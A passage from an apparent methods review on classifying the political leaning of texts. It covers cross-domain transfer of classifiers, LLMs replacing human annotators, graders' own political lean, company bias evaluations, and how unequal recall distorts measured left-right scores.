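None of this shows whether tweets are better or worse training material than other text, because the datasets also differ in their labels. The tweets have party labels, most news articles have publisher ratings, and GPT-4 supplied the leaning of its own statements. The tweets also come from members of the two parties, and Cohen and Ruths had already found that ordinary users are much harder to classify than politicians.

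Carefully written political texts can be poor training material too. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) describes a version of POLITICS fine-tuned on sentences from party manifestos. The author tested the model on 900 hand-labelled sentences from speeches in the British House of Commons. Its F1 was 0.51 for left-wing sentences, 0.49 for neutral ones and 0.26 for right-wing ones. The model's performance dropped even though both kinds of text come from politicians and cover the same policies.

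### Congress, news sites and wikis

In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text* (2017), Yan, Lavoie and Das compared three sources of American political writing. They used speeches from the Congressional Record, news articles from the left-leaning site Salon and the right-leaning site Townhall, and encyclopedia articles from the liberal RationalWiki and its rival Conservapedia. They labelled the speeches by the speaker's party and the articles by the website they came from.

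They mainly used logistic regression, which gives each two-word phrase a liberal or conservative weight. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen conservative text as more conservative than a randomly chosen liberal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training text | Tested on Congress | Tested on news sites | Tested on wikis |
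|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| News sites | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Only the classifier trained on text from Congress and tested on the news sites worked at all well. An adaptation method, which looks for features that two kinds of text share, raised its score from 0.67 to just 0.69.

Yan and colleagues then used the three classifiers to rank 500 Wikipedia administrators by the political leaning of their edits. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. The administrator the Congress-trained classifier ranked most liberal came 282nd with the news-trained one and 487th with the wiki-trained one. A researcher using only one of these classifiers would have obtained a plausible ranking and had no reason to doubt it.

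Yan and colleagues considered two explanations: either the adaptation method had failed to find an idea of left and right common to the three sources, or there was no common idea to find. To decide between them, they trained a model on part of the news data and added the labelled speeches. They reasoned that the speeches should not reduce accuracy if both sets of labels expressed the same idea. Adding the speeches never improved accuracy, and it reduced accuracy once the training set included at least a tenth of the news articles. They concluded that "from Salon or Townhall" and "from a Democrat or a Republican" are different concepts.

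That conclusion is plausible but doesn't quite follow. The speeches far outnumbered the articles, by 18,958 to 1,826 in 2010, for example. A simple model trained on both would adjust its weights mostly to the vocabulary of Congress, which could make it worse at classifying news even if left and right meant the same in both places. Because the news came from only one website on each side, the model could also learn each site's house style, although the researchers removed words typical of each source.

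Language also changes. A classifier trained on news articles from 2006 had an AUC of 0.87 on articles from 2007, but its accuracy declined considerably on those from later years. Proxy labels also become less reliable over time. Ram, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Extreme Ideologies in Shifting Landscapes*, note that endorsing Mitt Romney was a sign of right-wing views in 2012 but a weaker one after Trump's election. They recommend labelling users by the news sites they link to, because people share links to the same sites for years and on several platforms.

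### When the text changes but the label doesn't

In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, a 2019 follow-up, Yan, Das and colleagues sorted the speeches and news articles into 40 topics and trained a separate classifier for each. How well the classifiers transferred from Congress to news depended heavily on the topic. The AUC on news articles was 0.82 for the five topics on which the classifiers did best within Congress, and 0.64 for the five on which they did worst. The best topics included health care, climate change and foreign policy, while abortion and parliamentary procedure were among the worst. Researchers can therefore choose topics by ranking them on the speeches alone, without labels for the news articles.

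Congress and the news sites probably share some language because journalists pick up phrases from politicians. New three-word phrases tended to appear in Congress first and on the news sites a median of six days later. Such borrowing would also explain why transfer in the other direction was so weak. In the published version, Yan and colleagues also report some success in predicting the wikis' leaning from congressional speeches.

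The most useful experiment for separating the effects of text and label used speeches in the House of Representatives and press releases by House members, both labeled with the member's party. The researchers pooled all of a member's texts before classifying them. A model trained on speeches had an AUC of 0.94 on other members' speeches and 0.99 on press releases. One trained on press releases had an AUC of 0.98 on other members' press releases and 0.93 on speeches. Changing the kind of text while keeping the meaning of the label therefore did little harm to performance.

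Pooling makes the task much easier than classifying single texts. The model may also have benefited from training on text by the same members it was tested on. When Yan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same kind of text, they left the tested member out of the training data, but they apparently didn't do so when they trained it on speeches and tested it on press releases. The model could therefore have learned a member's pet phrases from the speeches and recognised them in the press releases. It also learned little beyond party, since within each party its scores were hardly any use for predicting how liberal or conservative a member's votes were.

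### A German model trained on applause

In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) also based their labels on party, but used parties' reactions to a text instead of its author's membership. Stenographers in the German parliament, the Bundestag, record which parties applaud or heckle a speech. If the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left applaud a call for more humanitarian aid, the speech is labelled as approved by those three parties. This produced 32,246 labelled statements without anyone having to judge their ideology.

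The second source was the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online voter guide for which parties state whether they agree with specific policies. It supplied 1,751 statements with the parties' own answers. A language model then rewrote the texts from both sources in five styles, including tweets, which gave about 570,000 training examples.

The classifier estimates the probability $p_i$ that each of six parties would agree with a text. To turn these into one score, Schneider and colleagues placed the parties on a semicircle, with the Left at −90 degrees, the liberal Free Democrats at 0 and the far-right AfD at 90. They calculated the other positions from the Wahl-O-Mat answers. The Greens' answers were closer to the Left's than to the Free Democrats', which put them at −65 degrees. If $\theta_i$ is a party's angle, the horizontal and vertical parts of the combined vector are

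$$x = \sum_i p_i \sin\theta_i, \qquad y = \sum_i p_i \cos\theta_i$$

and the vector's angle divided by 90 degrees is the score, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A sentence in favour of good day care, all-day schools and flexible work scored about −0.33.

The formula gives unstable scores when the two ends of the spectrum agree, as the Left and the AfD do in opposing military aid to Ukraine. Suppose the model gives the Left a probability of 0.80, the AfD 0.78 and every other party 0.01. The two large vectors almost cancel, and the score is −0.53. If the Left and the AfD swap probabilities, the score becomes 0.20, so a trivial difference moves the text from clearly left to slightly right.

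The first test used 535,200 tweets by 597 members of the Bundestag, each labelled with its author's party. Accuracy reached 86.4 percent for tweets of at least 100 words but only 50 to 65 percent for short ones, which is still much better than guessing if the model had to choose among six equally common parties. A standard post on X has room for roughly 40 words, so few posts are long enough for the higher figure to apply. As in the comparison of speeches with press releases, the type of text changed more than the meaning of the label did, and many of the tweets' authors had probably also spoken in the debates used for training.

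The second test used about ten million articles from 33 German news outlets. Schneider and colleagues filtered out non-political articles, averaged the scores for each outlet and compared them with ratings by 1,148 members of the public. The best model's average error was 0.172 on the scale from −1 to 1, after they had adjusted the positions of some parties to fit these same outlets. Before the adjustment, the error was 0.185, which is the fairer estimate for new outlets.

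A program that rated every outlet as exactly centrist would have had an average error of about 0.30, according to the published ratings. The best model did clearly better, but four of the study's 13 models did worse before the adjustment. The result is also weak evidence of how well the models rate individual articles, because each outlet's score averages thousands of them. Schneider and colleagues report that one of their better models rated the anarchist slogan "Property is theft" at 0.78, well to the right.

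Schneider and colleagues compared the public's ratings of outlets with those of nine extensively trained raters in another study, and found a correlation of about 0.95 for the outlets that both had covered. For well-known newspapers, at least, averaging many laypeople's ratings ranked outlets almost as well as a small trained team did. This may not hold for judging a single unfamiliar sentence, which is a different task.

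### Adding information about theme and tone

Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, tested whether a model transfers better if it also learns what an article is about and how positive it sounds. They trained RoBERTa further on 339,215 news articles. The basic version combined recovering hidden words with a triplet loss, which moves articles from the same political side closer together. Other versions also trained the model to predict an article's themes, tone or both, using labels from GDELT, a large database of world news.

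They then fine-tuned each model for several tasks, three of which included something unfamiliar. The scores are F1 out of 100, and the last row averages the scores for "against" and "in favour".

| What was new in the test | Plain RoBERTa | Basic extra training | With themes | With tone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers (AllSides labels) | 34.4 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Facets of ideology (MITweet) | 27.5 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
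| Target of the stance (Donald Trump) | 19.9 | 34.5 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 30.8 |

On articles from new publishers, themes raised the score by 1.7 points over the basic training. Chatterjee and Bauer treat this result as exploratory because they used the same test articles to choose their training settings. All five scores are also close to the 33 expected from guessing.

The basic training halved the share of left-wing and right-wing articles that the model put on the opposite side, from 43 to 21 percent, but the share it put on the correct side also fell slightly, from 42 to 39 percent. Mostly, the model now labelled more of these articles "centre", about 40 percent instead of 15 percent. Such mistakes might be preferable to opposite-side ones in a study that compares left-wing and right-wing outlets, but the model had not become better at recognising either side.

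The MITweet test kept the text the same and changed the question, the reverse of the experiment with press releases. All the tweets came from one collection, and the same project had labelled them. Chatterjee and Bauer trained the model on some of the twelve facets of ideology and tested it on others. Plain RoBERTa scored 50.7 when the training data included all the facets, but 27.5 on new facets. On the new facets, it also put 62 percent of the left-wing and right-wing labels on the wrong side, worse than chance. Neither themes nor tone made any real difference.

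MITweet's labelling scheme, which counts support for individual rights as right-wing, probably accounts for much of this. A model that has learned the usual pattern from other facets will often be wrong on "personal right", which was the worst of the new facets, with an F1 of 8.9. The model had trained on thousands of tweets from the same collection, so the type of text was familiar, but the meaning of the labels had changed. Together with the results for press releases, this suggests that differences between labels can reduce performance more than differences between kinds of text, though the two experiments used different models and measures.

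Extra training helped most with a new target. The model had learned to detect stances towards atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and abortion, and the researchers tested it on tweets about Trump. The basic extra training raised the score from 19.9 to 34.5. Adding themes and tone lowered it, though none of the reductions was statistically clear. Even the best score was less than half of the 70.8 that plain RoBERTa reached on familiar targets. The best-scoring model also classified 51 percent of pro-Trump tweets as anti-Trump, compared with 29 percent for plain RoBERTa, so a researcher couldn't rely on it to measure support for Trump.

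## Large language models in place of expert annotators

A fine-tuned encoder needs new labels whenever the question or the kind of text changes. A large language model such as GPT-4 can instead follow a written instruction, called a prompt, much as a human coder follows a codebook. If its labels are good enough, researchers could do without expert annotators and the encoders trained on their labels.

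### Naming the party behind a tweet

*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) compared how well GPT-4, experts and crowd workers could identify US politicians' parties from their tweets during the 2020 election. GPT-4 was more accurate and more consistent than either group, and no more biased.

In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), Törnberg extended the test to 11 countries, usually with 250 tweets from each of the two largest parties. The prompt named the country, the dates and the two parties, and asked for an educated guess. In every country, GPT-4 beat a word-counting model and a BERT model, each trained on 10,000 tweets. In the United States, the only country with human coders, GPT-4 was 93.4 percent accurate, again more accurate than the experts and the crowd. Its reliability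 across small changes to the instructions was 0.982, so asking it again will usually repeat any mistake in the first answer.

Törnberg found that GPT-4 could label tweets that depend on unstated background knowledge, but the trained models could not. Some of the tweets required knowing where the US parties stood on a local airport in Oklahoma, or where the Swedish parties stood on the number of wolves. However, the BERT model was the standard version pretrained on English, so it was a weak baseline for Swedish or Polish tweets.

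The US accuracy is also surprisingly high. Törnberg writes that a significant share of the tweets, such as birthday wishes to staff, are nearly impossible to guess. If GPT-4 got half of those right by chance and all the others right, its 93.4 percent accuracy would mean that only about 13 percent were unguessable. Perhaps such tweets are rarer than Törnberg thought. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the tweets with their authors' names attached, since the 2020 election took place before its training data ended.

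Every politician's party is on record, so Törnberg could score experts and models on this task against answers that neither had supplied. Most stance labelling has no such record, so someone has to read a tweet and decide whether it supports a border wall, for example. Skill at identifying parties is also only indirect evidence of skill at detecting stance, since even a nonpolitical tweet can reveal its author's party.

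### When experts supply the correct answers

When a test treats experts' labels as the correct answers, no model can score higher than the experts, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake. Törnberg adds that such tests favour fine-tuned models, which are trained on the same coders' labels and so can learn to reproduce their errors.

Several comparisons show only that language models can replace annotators who are cheaper than experts. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), three trained political science students, US crowd workers with good records and GPT-3.5 all received the same written instructions, and GPT-3.5 did better than the crowd workers. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues measured how accurately models and outsourced coders reproduced expert labels on Spanish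 news articles. The tasks included identifying political criticism, and the models did better, especially on tasks that required understanding the context.

There is a way to test whether a model is better than the experts even without a known answer. Suppose there are two equally common labels, each of two experts is right about 85 percent of texts, the model is right about 95 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The experts then agree with each other on

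$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.75$$

of the texts, while the model agrees with either expert on

$$0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.15 \approx 0.82$$

A model that agrees with each expert more often than the experts agree with each other is probably more accurate than they are. This comparison is less reliable for experts who trained together, because shared habits raise their agreement without making them more accurate. It also requires each expert's original labels, which many projects discard after settling disagreements.

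### Scoring British manifestos with prompts

Two studies reused the British manifestos whose sentences experts and crowd workers had rated for Benoit and colleagues. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked language models to place each sentence between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if it had no relevant content. If $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $n$ is the number of sentences that received a score, the manifesto's position is

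$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Because $n$ leaves out the "NA" sentences, extra pages on unrelated subjects don't move a party's score towards the centre, whereas they do in the Manifesto Project's score. The best models' positions had a correlation above 0.90 with the experts', about as high as the crowd's. Giving a model the whole manifesto in one prompt worked less well.

Le Mens and Gallego also trained BERT on the crowd's ratings of the manifesto sentences. BERT did no better than the best large language models, which were given no training examples. The comparison is reasonably fair, although the large language models' pretraining data may have included the manifestos and commentary on them.

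One test of language models used 900 tweets by members of Congress, all posted after GPT-4's training data ended so that GPT-4 would not have seen them in training. For comparison, 597 people each rated 30 of the tweets on a left-right scale. The best models were about as accurate as the average of four or more raters. Labelling the tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with people.

BERT did worse on this test, especially at telling apart members of the same party. For this test, Le Mens and Gallego had trained it on about a million congressional tweets labelled by party. Moderate and radical Republicans get the same label, so BERT had little chance to learn the difference. The result is therefore evidence against training on party labels at least as much as against BERT.

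In *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, Ncib tested the models on single sentences as well as whole manifestos. The data were 13,304 sentences filtered for economic content. Ncib fine-tuned the encoders on 1,000 expert-labeled sentences and gave the language models only a prompt, which in one case included three examples.

| Model | F1, left | F1, neutral | F1, right | Correlation with experts, whole manifestos |
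|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompt only | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, three examples | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| POLITICS, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o's labels for single sentences often differed from the experts', but its scores for whole manifestos matched theirs almost perfectly because, as with human coders, most of its mistakes cancelled out over hundreds of sentences. GPT-4o is therefore much more reliable for estimating a party's position than for labelling single sentences, for example to train a classifier.

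The overall correlation also depends heavily on the large differences between parties. Among the Conservative manifestos alone, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the experts' scores but 0.84 with the crowd's. There were only six of these manifestos, so neither figure is reliable. A correlation of 0.09 from six cases is compatible with a true value from about −0.78 to 0.84.

More training labels might have narrowed the gap between the encoders and the language models. The correlation for POLITICS rose from 0.60 with 600 training sentences to 0.86 with 1,000, and may not have peaked.

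Entailment models did worst. Political DEBATE, which Burnham and colleagues built for political texts, correlated with the experts at −0.77, so it tended to place left-wing manifestos on the right. The wording of Ncib's hypothesis probably contributed to this, because it defined right-wing, left-wing and neutral content at length before naming the label to be tested, and entailment models work best with one short claim.

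Researchers disagree about whether prompting beats fine-tuning. Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott report that prompts with a few examples outperformed conventional supervised models on a range of political science tasks and were comparable to expert and crowd coding. But Ncib cites a comparison by Bucher and Martini in which small fine-tuned BERT-style models clearly beat ChatGPT and Claude Opus, prompted without examples, on every task. The best choice seems to depend on how many good labels a project already has and how closely the labeled texts match the ones it will classify.

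### Training a language model on expert labels

Researchers can also fine-tune a large language model on expert labels. A study of US interest groups' statements on trade policy compared this with several alternatives. The researchers used eight categories to separate paragraphs that inform readers about a policy from those that appeal to loyalties or values. Making this distinction requires some knowledge of trade policy. For example, a paragraph that mentions the environment might describe a clause in a trade agreement, which is information, or accuse a foreign government of tolerating pollution, which is an appeal.

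The experts were the lead researcher and two extensively trained undergraduates. Each week they labelled 100 paragraphs and met to discuss disagreements, for a total of 3,192 paragraphs and 390 hours of work. The researchers used 1,692 paragraphs for training and 1,000 for testing. They used the test paragraphs to compare the models with five freelance coders, who had received three weeks of feedback, and with crowd workers who had passed a screening test.

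GPT-4 with only a prompt was about as accurate as a single freelance coder. The majority votes of the freelancers and of the crowd were both more accurate than any one coder. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 3 all did about equally well, and even the weakest was almost five percentage points more accurate than the majority votes.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage over the freelancers, who had a codebook and some feedback, because they had learned from 1,692 of the expert team's decisions, including its habits in borderline cases. RoBERTa learned from the same examples and did clearly worse, so the large models' greater general knowledge evidently helped too. The result shows that a language model can reproduce a team's judgements on new paragraphs, but not that those judgements are right.

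Fine-tuning GPT-3 cost less than $20 per category. Nearly all the expense was for the experts' 390 hours of work. Fine-tuning made that work more useful but didn't replace it.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* reports a similar gain on news articles with left, centre or right labels from AllSides. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 50.1 with only a prompt and 72.5 after fine-tuning. The larger Llama 3.3 had 54.6 with only a prompt.

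Some of the 22-point gain may come from recognising publishers, which BERT learned to do on an earlier AllSides collection that this one builds on. Testing on articles from unfamiliar outlets would show how much of the gain remains.

The researchers also examined how strongly an article's tone towards Donald Trump affected its label. They coded left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, then estimated how far the label moved when an article was one standard deviation more positive about him.

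| Source of the labels | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| AllSides staff | 0.043 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3, prompt only | 0.106 |

Llama's labels more than doubled the apparent effect of tone. This may be partly because Llama also supplied the tone scores, so its errors on the two tasks could be related. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning also exaggerated the effect. Between articles with fairly negative and fairly positive coverage of Trump, its labels shifted by 0.255, compared with 0.135 for the human labels. Models without fine-tuning seem to rely on tone more than the AllSides staff did, much as some rules for labelling tweets treated a complaint as a sign of opposition.

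### Postgraduates' labels and the models of 2026

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) needed a classifier for hundreds of thousands of documents from the datasets used to train language models. They wanted to know how many leaned left or right, and whether the documents' positions matched the models' answers.

To choose a classifier, Ceron and colleagues used 4,434 articles from the 94 most visited US news outlets of 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in political science or a related subject, hired on the freelance platform Upwork, had rated every article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). When they disagreed, an undergraduate chose the rating, so the least trained of the three decided the hardest articles. Ceron and colleagues converted the ratings into 1,148 left-leaning, 2,659 neutral and 627 right-leaning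 articles, then dropped enough neutral articles to match the number of left-leaning ones.

They tried 14 prompts with each of five language models and also fine-tuned ModernBERT, the newer encoder that can read long articles. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.66 | 0.73 |
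| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, large, fine-tuned | – | 0.59 |
| ModernBERT, base, fine-tuned | – | 0.50 |

With a good prompt, every language model did much better than the encoders. But the prompt that worked best for Llama was the worst for each of the other four models. Researchers therefore need expert-labelled texts to test prompts on each model, even if they don't use those texts for training, because they can't tell how well a prompt will work by reading it or from its results on another model.

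The final prompt Ceron and colleagues chose instructs the model to look for partisan terms, listing "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax", the official name, as left-leaning. A model that followed this literally would classify a neutral report on the tax as slightly left-wing.

The final classifier combined Qwen3.5 and Gemma and had a macro F1 of 0.73. It found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of those it missed as neutral. These scores are probably a little too high, because Ceron and colleagues used the same articles to choose the models and the prompt. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes by the human annotators, who were two postgraduates and an undergraduate.

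News articles differ from most training data, so the team built a second test set of 200 documents from a training dataset. Two annotators recorded whether each document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.655 and ranged from 0.48 for restrictive financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection. The annotators evidently found support for protecting the environment easier to recognise than support for tight public finances.

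The team then converted these labels into 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents. The classifier's F1 on these documents was 0.88 for left and 0.87 for right. This test was easier than the one on news because it had no neutral documents, so the classifier could not wrongly label a neutral text as partisan. In the training data, more than nine in ten documents counted as neutral.

Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across the eight policies, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the models' answers (0.88 on average). Ceron and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show that the data caused the answers. They also warn that the classifier may have missed many left-leaning documents.

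### When the grader has its own lean

Several earlier studies found that language models lean left. If researchers use one model to judge whether another's answers are left-wing, its own lean might lead it to label left-wing answers neutral, which would make a biased model look balanced.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, found some evidence of political bias in GPT-3.5's labels. Their main dataset had 1,022 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5 percent of the left-leaning articles as centrist, and a smaller share of the right-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a left-leaning bias in where the model places the centre.

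The left-leaning articles may simply have been harder to judge. They were longer, and Lin and colleagues report that the slanted sentences in them tended to come late in the text. The errors could therefore come from an inability to judge these articles rather than from the assumed political lean.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to continue the opening of each article and then classify the result. It labelled about 70 percent of the continuations as centrist, while two other methods, one based on vocabulary and the other on similarity to real articles, classified only about 15 percent that way. When the prompt included three human-written articles about the same event for comparison, GPT-3.5's labels followed much the same pattern as the similarity method's. The model may have been able to recognise slant but lacked a fixed standard for what counts as centrist.

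Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, built a reference point into their whole design. They took 2,100 human-written news articles and had nine models write new versions from the journalists' summaries. They then subtracted the original article's score from the new version's. If $\theta_m$ is the lean of the machine-written article, $\theta_h$ that of the original, and $b$ a constant error by the grader, the result is

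$$(\theta_m + b) - (\theta_h + b) = \theta_m - \theta_h$$

A grader's error cancels out of a comparison between two articles only if it is the same for both. Trhlik and Stenetorp found that it often differed. Each model they used as a grader rated machine-written articles in general as leaning one way, and its own articles as leaning further the same way. Llama 2-Chat rated the models' articles, especially its own, as further right than the other graders did, even though most of the evidence placed its writing on the left.

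Small models can err in the opposite direction. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) had Qwen-2.5-7B label tweets from MITweet, the dataset with twelve facets of ideology. They report that it answered "left" almost exclusively, whatever the correct label, but their scores suggest a milder problem. Qwen reached a macro F1 of 36.6 over three labels. A model that always gave the same answer could reach at most 33, because its F1 for the other two labels would be zero, so Qwen must have identified some centrist or right-wing tweets correctly.

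GPT-3.5 often called left-wing articles centrist, Llama 2-Chat rated machine-written articles as further right than other graders did, and Qwen used the label "left" too often. These results don't support a simple rule that a left-leaning model will label left-wing text as more moderate than it is. A model's answers to a political questionnaire are therefore not enough to predict its labelling errors, and researchers have to measure these on texts that people have labelled.

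### Ways to correct a grader's lean

One way to reduce bias is to average graders that err in opposite directions. In Trhlik and Stenetorp's tests, a fine-tuned version of POLITICS erred towards the left and a fine-tuned RoBERTa towards the right, and their average was less biased than either. They could choose this pair only because they had labelled articles to check the models against. Averaging two language models that err in the same direction wouldn't help.

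Xia and colleagues corrected the models' output directly. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and uses its internal vector for each tweet to calculate two numbers, the direction and size of an adjustment. It then raises or lowers the scores for left, centre and right before the model outputs a label. In effect, this adds a small trained layer to a large model, much as fine-tuning adds one to BERT. They trained the layer on 20 percent of the labelled tweets for each facet.

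| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, prompt only | 44.9% | 36.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, corrected | 65.9% | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompt only | 47.0% | 37.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, corrected | 66.8% | 50.8 |
| BERTweet, fine-tuned | 62.5% | 41.7 |

Prompting alone did worse than the fine-tuned encoder, BERTweet, but the corrected models did better. The accuracy figures may exaggerate that improvement, because BERTweet's accuracy was 62.5 percent here and 75.1 percent in the MITweet paper. Its macro F1 is close to the paper's figure, so the improvement on less common positions is more believable. Adding definitions of each facet to the prompt raised accuracy slightly but lowered macro F1.

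A third option is to check the result without a language model. Ceron and colleagues counted documents from known news outlets in three training datasets, using outlet labels based on the postgraduates' ratings, and again found more from the left than from the right. This is useful support, but 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning, so they were likely to find more documents from the left whatever the rest of the data contained.

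Researchers can also give the grader a narrower task, such as judging whether an answer agrees with a statement, as Faulborn and colleagues did with their classifier. The grader's political lean probably matters less for this task than for placing a text on a left-right scale, though it could still affect how the grader labels a hesitant answer.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade political bias

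AI companies now use language models to grade the political bias of their own products. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, describes an automatic evaluation of ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a specially trained grader scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased) for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
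- reinforcing the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side of an ambiguous topic
- refusing political questions without good reason

None of these requires the grader to place a reply on a left-right scale. A refusal, for instance, is fairly easy to recognise whatever the grader's political lean. Judging whether a reply favours one side is harder, because the grader needs an idea of what balanced coverage would include, and a left-leaning grader might not notice that a conservative argument is missing.

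Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* repeats OpenAI's own summary that its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The GPT-5 models scored 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors. The Decoder adds that strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than conservative ones. The 30 percent drop is good evidence of progress on the faults that the grader can detect, but it would not reveal a bias that the grader shares with the models.

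Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported political-bias results for each new model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its evaluation method, Paired Prompts, was described in detail that November. The company sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, and a grader judges whether the model treated them equally. For example, a model asked for one essay in favour of gun control and one against it would be treating the requests unequally if it answered one with a long, persuasive essay and the other with three cautious sentences.

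Comparing two replies removes any error that affects both equally, such as a grader's general preference for long answers. It does not remove political favouritism. Suppose the two essays have the same quality $q$, but the grader adds a bonus $a$ to essays it agrees with. The difference it sees is

$$(q + a) - q = a$$

so it would report a bias in a model that had treated both requests equally. If the essay on the grader's favoured side were actually worse by $a$, the grader would see no difference at all.

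Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the company also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, while GPT-5's came from the answers it wrote, so Anthropic couldn't set an identical confidence threshold for both.

The two graders' results for even-handedness differed most for Llama 4, a model from Meta. Anthropic's staff read some of the replies and found that the graders had interpreted even-handedness differently. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The staff could not have told from the agreement figures alone whether the graders differed over politics or over the meaning of the instructions.

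Grading with a competitor's model is a good way to find errors peculiar to Claude, but it is less useful for finding a lean the two models share, since both would give the same wrong grade. To look for a shared lean, Anthropic or an outside researcher could have people from the left and the right grade replies to the same 250 prompts, without telling them which model wrote each reply, and compare each group's grades with those of the two models.

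## How labelling errors change a measured political lean

Researchers usually want to know whether a newspaper, a party or a chatbot leans left more than how a single text is labelled, so they compute a score from the label counts. If labelling errors occur at a steady rate, counting more texts does not remove their effect on the score.

### From recall to a shifted score

Take a collection in which every text is either left or right, and let $L$ be the true share on the left. The classifier recognises a share $l$ of the left-wing texts (its recall on the left) and a share $r$ of the right-wing ones. The texts it labels "left" are the left-wing texts it recognises plus the right-wing texts it gets wrong:

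$$L_{\text{obs}} = L\,l + (1-L)(1-r)$$

The score is the right share minus the left share, so a collection that is 60 percent left and 40 percent right has a true score of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. If recall is 0.90 on both sides, the observed left share is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 and the observed score is −0.16, which understates the lean by a fifth.

Now let recall on the right fall to 0.75. The observed left share is 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64 and the score is −0.28, so the collection looks 40 percent further left than it is. Writing $S$ for the true score and rearranging shows why errors can work in both directions:

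$$S_{\text{obs}} = (l + r - 1)\,S + (r - l)$$

The factor $l + r - 1$ shrinks every score towards zero, and the term $r - l$ moves every score towards the side that the classifier recognises better. If recall is equal for both sides, the scores only shrink. In the second example, the shift of −0.15 is larger than the effect of the shrinkage.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out at one mix of left-wing and right-wing texts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this mix for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra applies here. If recall is 0.90 for left-wing texts and 0.75 for right-wing texts, the errors cancel when 71 percent of the texts are left-wing. A source with a smaller share of left-wing texts will look further left than it is, and a source with a larger share will look less left than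 it is.

### Why accuracy hides the direction

Accuracy adds up the correct labels on both sides, so very different classifiers can have the same accuracy. All four in this table label 84 percent of the same collection correctly:

| Recall on left | Recall on right | Accuracy | Measured score (true score −0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 84% | −0.28 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 84% | −0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 84% | −0.04 |
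| 0.75 | 0.975 | 84% | 0.08 |

The last classifier measures a left-leaning collection as right-leaning. Macro F1 does not separate the classifiers either, since it is between 0.83 and 0.84 for all four.

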